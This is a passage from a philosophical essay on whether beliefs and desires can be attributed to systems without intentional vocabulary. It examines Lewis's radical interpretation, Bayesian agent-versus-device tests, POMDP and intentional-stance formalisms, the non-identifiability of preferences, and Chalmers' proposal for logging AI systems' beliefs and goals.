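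| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same in his language and in ours | The meanings of our own sentences |

Beliefs, desires and meanings appear throughout the table, but mostly as unknowns, and we can solve for several unknowns at once. The principle of charity is harder to state without intentional notions, because it relies on what we would believe in Karl's place, which depends on how we think. Lewis supposes that Karl shares our method of learning from evidence and our basic values. We could express that method in the broad physical vocabulary, as a function from sensory inputs to probabilities, but we would choose the function based on what we consider reasonable.

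We can't simply drop Charity, because Rationalization alone rules out very few interpretations. If Karl raises his arm, he may want a taxi, or he may want his hand to be further from the centre of the Earth. Whatever he does, we could credit him with a desire to do it.

Lewis thought that if two solutions met every constraint perfectly but really differed, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since facts about others of Karl's kind also matter. The mathematical tests that follow examine one system at a time, so by his later standard they may leave out relevant facts.

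### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison of the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* hypothesis predicts each output directly from the inputs and earlier outputs. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal and a model of the surroundings, and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action for that goal.

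For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. For a program that plays the board game go, a device description may be mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

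The calculation gives agents and devices equal chances at the start. Within each group, a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to state can receive a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Let *G* be the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed behaviour, taking these weights into account, and let *D* be the same for the device hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

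*P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)*.

Suppose the device hypothesis is that the lectern stays put, and the agent hypothesis is that it wants to stay put and acts accordingly. Both predict its stillness perfectly. If the agent hypothesis takes, say, 10 more bits to state, the odds against it are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, so the test classifies the lectern as a device.

But the odds remain 1,024 to 1 against agency however long we watch the lectern, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions. They come entirely from the lengths of the hypotheses, which depend on the language we use. In a language that made the agent hypothesis 11 bits shorter and left the other unchanged, the odds would be 2 to 1 *in favour* of agency, and watching the lectern stay still would never correct them. When hypotheses make different predictions, enough observation can outweigh a difference in length.

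Allowing every possible program as a device hypothesis creates a further problem. One such program computes the best move for winning at chess and makes it. It is a device description, but it contains a planner and a goal. It is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner, which is fixed. So the odds in favour of agency could never exceed a fixed limit, however long we watched a chess player.

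Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising programs for the time they take as well as for their length. But the time penalty doesn't count the planning in agent hypotheses, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising agent hypotheses more heavily, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. This is sensible, but whoever sets the penalty also helps to decide which systems count as agents.

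They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predicted its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The agent hypotheses were that it was heading for one of the balloons. Their figures give these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better hypothesis | Odds |
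|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classified it as an agent if the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal, and as a device if they didn't. So the result depends on which kinds of agent we consider. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that these trials used only small grids. They also assumed that an agent would know the layout of the grid, so they tested for goals but not for false beliefs.

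### Reading beliefs off internal states

Lewis allows us to know more about Karl than his behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also use a system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the problem of choosing actions that bring rewards without seeing the full state of the world. To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, we assign each of its physical states a probability distribution over possible states of the world. When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose distribution is the one Bayes' rule requires. In every state, its output must be the best action given that state's distribution and the rewards.

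Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. We interpret the number as the probability that the world is in condition 1 and not condition 2. Suppose the number is 0.5 and the machine gives output 2. According to the interpretation, the world will then be in condition 1 with probability 0.45. Signal 1 arrives 90 per cent of the time in condition 1 and 40 per cent of the time in condition 2. If it does arrive, Bayes' rule requires a new probability of

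*(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648*.

The machine's rule for changing its state also gives 0.648. If signal 2 had arrived instead, both would have given 0.12. The machine gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, which is the best policy for the rewards in the example. A second signal 2 in a row would lower the number to about 0.105, so the output would change from 2 to 1.

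Biehl and Virgo require a system's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so the world in the interpretation doesn't have to match the real one. This allows for error, which was hard to account for in many causal theories of content. But their definition is too broad, because the lectern meets it. Suppose we treat the lectern as having a single internal state, and interpret that state as certainty that the world is in the only condition it could be in. This belief never needs updating, and if staying put earns the highest reward, the lectern always does the best thing.

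The definition is also too strict for people such as Mrs Gardner, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and perfect choices. Biehl and Virgo present it as one precise example of what a definition could look like, and say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism.

### Can we interpret everything as an agent?

The lectern can pass under other definitions too. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system by how it would respond to any series of inputs, ignoring what is inside it. They call this description a *transducer*. At each step, the transducer gives the probabilities of the possible outputs, and after each input and output it becomes a new transducer.

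We interpret the system by imagining a *teleo-environment*, which responds to the system's actions and may produce an event that counts as success. The system may not be able to tell when it has succeeded. If no other behaviour gives a higher chance of succeeding at least once, the system behaves as an ideally rational agent would in that environment. The environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

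Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success is impossible. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, also prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour in some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For example, staying still is the lectern's only best behaviour in an environment that offers a 50 per cent chance of success at each step until the lectern moves, and none afterwards. If it never moves, it is certain to succeed eventually, but if it moved after two steps, its chance would be only 75 per cent. Random behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is best, each of them must do equally well.

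McGregor and colleagues consider this a challenge to anyone who hopes to identify agents by something special in their behaviour. The challenge succeeds against a test of only whether an interpretation exists, but it is weaker against Orseau's comparison, which depends on how long the interpretation is. An environment designed to fit a complicated behaviour has to contain that whole behaviour, so its description will usually be long. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer may involve agents' limited abilities.

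They also found that an agent's goal can affect how its beliefs seem to change. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. It has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at once and entering room X. Otherwise it enters room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring another success in X, while only action B would bring success in Y. The system is probably in X, but it should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. Choosing B rather than A raises its chance of at least one success from 0.9 to 1.

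So the system behaves as though it were certain that it was in Y. But we could also interpret it as believing that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. This is the circle of belief and desire again, and here no further observation of behaviour could rule out either interpretation.

Limits on memory change some of these results. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He takes the first exit if he always turns off, and misses both if he never does. His best strategy is to turn off with probability 0.5 at each exit, which gives him a 25 per cent chance of taking the second. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely best for an agent with a poor memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that their rule for updating beliefs can also fail for such agents.

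The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world, although we ordinarily do. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits, but not that the number of biscuits multiplied by itself is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. Similarly, if Jones is the Mad Strangler, the framework couldn't distinguish the belief that Jones is harmless from the belief that the Mad Strangler is.

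### From physical reasoning to beliefs and goals

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) imagine a scientist who has never thought of anything as having a mind. If we asked her where Sally will look for her marble, she wouldn't understand "look for". They argue that ordinary physical reasoning could still lead her to something very like beliefs and goals.

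She studies a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under that chute by the time the ball drops. She doesn't know how the blob works, but she can predict what it will do next from where it will end up. Because it never exceeds a certain speed, she can work out which side it must be on after three seconds to reach the chute in time.

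She can do this with probabilities too. Suppose that half of all releases normally send the ball left, that the ball takes its normal route 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90 per cent of the time. In 100 trials, we expect about 50 releases that normally send the ball left. The blob can go right on one of these only if it ends up under the wrong chute, which happens about 10 times in the 100 trials, or if the ball leaves its normal route, which happens about once. Even if all 11 of these exceptions fall among the 50 trials, the blob goes left in at least 39 of the 50, or 78 per cent.

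In another experiment, a box closes around the slope soon after the ball starts rolling. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field that sends the ball to the other chute. The box is lead-lined and hangs in a vacuum, so she has good reason to think the blob can't detect the change. She should expect the blob to head for the chute where the ball would normally come out. Her prediction has the same form as one about an agent with a goal and a false belief, but she reached it by thinking about causes and typical outcomes.

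McGregor and Chrisley think Dennett made the gap between the two stances look wider than it is. They point out that he defines the intentional stance in terms of belief, and belief in terms of the stance. They also argue that Dennett's Martian finds the Earthling's successful prediction miraculous only because the Martian always calculates forwards from one moment to the next. Suppose an Earthling sees that nothing on a slope could stop a rock, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian would find this prediction just as miraculous, even though rocks have no beliefs. This is a good objection because it shows that the Martian's surprise is not evidence of anything special about minds.

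McGregor and Chrisley describe the scientist herself as reasoning and expecting, so they don't claim to have removed intentional terms altogether. Their conditions also require that working backwards from an outcome be the most practical way to predict the blob, and what is most practical depends on what the scientist knows. The conditions may also apply very widely. Young sunflowers, for example, turn back towards the east before sunrise. If someone turned a plant round in the dark, it would presumably face the wrong way at dawn, and we could say it "believes" the sun will rise there. McGregor and Chrisley can accept this, since they claim to have found only belief-like and goal-like states, but Bennett would ask whether one simple mechanism explains everything the plant does.

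### One behaviour, opposite desires

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without some assumption about the planner, the behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

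Suppose a woman always takes her umbrella when it rains. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for taking the umbrella | Reward for leaving it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Indifferent: takes it whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Takes it |

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the anti-rational one, which needs only two more minus signs than the rational one. We can reverse the signs in any explanation, so an accurate account of what someone wants is about as simple as one in which she wants the exact opposite.

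All three explanations are also nearly as simple as any explanation could be. An explanation has to generate the woman's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than that behaviour, and these three add very little to it, assuming the programming language can express steps such as "pick the highest" briefly. But even the rational explanation in the table assigns reward to whatever she does, which leaves no room for mistakes. An account that we would accept must specify when people fail to get what they want and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that this makes it considerably more complicated.

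Lewis lets us use more than behaviour. If we could change what the woman wants and her actions changed to match, that would count against the indifferent planner. The anti-rational planner is harder to rule out by looking inside her. Suppose her brain stores a number for each action and she takes the action with the highest number. We can describe this mechanism by calling the numbers rewards, or by reversing their signs and saying that she takes the action with the lowest reward.

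Lewis's Rationalization constraint excludes the anti-rational planner, because it requires the woman's desires to make sense of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such added constraints "normative assumptions", but this one may just be part of what "want" means. Someone who says that the woman wants to get wet but reliably does the opposite of what she wants seems to be using "want" in a new way.

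But the meaning of "want" doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The digits may have made people want the goods more, or made them misjudge how much they wanted them. Opinions about which choices are irrational vary between cultures, and a person may change her mind about this when someone argues with her. Lewis would look for another constraint. Dennett could say that in some of these cases there is no further fact about what the person wants.

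### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The need for extra assumptions may extend beyond desires. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can decide whether something is an agent only relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition involves a choice:

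- *Boundary:* We could count a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action:* Whether a causal model identifies an agent can depend on which variables we put in it.
- *Goal:* A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the "goal" of doing so, unless we adopt a principle that excludes such goals.
- *Adaptation:* A system that always responds in the same way to the same input adapts to its inputs in one sense, but follows a fixed rule in another.

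Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that these choices are arbitrary, but they don't formally prove it. Something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary or unreal. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both are physical facts. Physical facts could likewise determine whether something is an agent relative to each frame.

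The choice of a principle about goals matters more than the choice of boundary. We find an agent wherever we draw the boundary around the person with the stick, but a permissive principle about goals would make the lectern an agent too. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain, which is close to Dennett's own criterion.

### Lewis's problem for AI systems

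Chalmers raises a version of Lewis's problem for artificial intelligence in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would record as many as possible of an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar states over time. One entry might be "Goal: I win this game of chess." He notes that Lewis had suggested a possible format for the entries. For people, we have only partial records like this, based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known links with brain states. Chalmers would also like the log to include the mechanisms responsible for each state where possible. But even a complete record of the mechanisms wouldn't answer Lewis's question, because we would still need a rule for determining which goal or belief a given mechanism realises.

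### What do the tests take for granted?

| Approach | Intentional terms it still needs | Standard of rationality | What an observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Our own beliefs, values and meanings, unless mathematical functions replace them | Maximise expected utility, and reason roughly as we do | Which ways of reasoning and which values count as reasonable |
| Orseau and colleagues | None | Usually take the best action for a goal | The language, the starting weights and the possible goals |
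| Biehl and Virgo | None | Update exactly by Bayes' rule and choose perfectly | The imagined world and its rewards |
| McGregor and colleagues | None | Maximise the chance of at least one success | One of many suitable environments |
| McGregor and Chrisley | None for the blob, but several for the scientist | None beyond reaching a typical outcome | Which outcomes count as typical and which predictions as practical |

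A standard of rationality can belong to the broad physical vocabulary. "Takes the action with the highest expected utility" describes a relation between actions and numbers. We can use it to predict what a system will do without claiming that the system *ought* to do it, whether or not we accept the argument that belief is essentially normative. So three of these approaches do describe something like belief and desire without using intentional terms. We don't get the idea of looking for systems that maximise a quantity and calling that quantity "desire" from physics, just as we didn't get the name "water" for H₂O from physics.

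The observer's choices are a greater difficulty. Without an added way to rank interpretations, a lectern passes two of the tests that need no intentional terms. Only Orseau's comparison includes such a ranking, and it depends on the choice of a language and a set of starting weights. A small change in either could reverse the result for a thermostat, which is tolerable if thermostats really are borderline cases. It would be much worse if an equally reasonable choice classified the lectern as an agent or Mrs Gardner as a device. Nobody has shown that this can't happen, since the test has so far been applied only to a triangle and some balloons.
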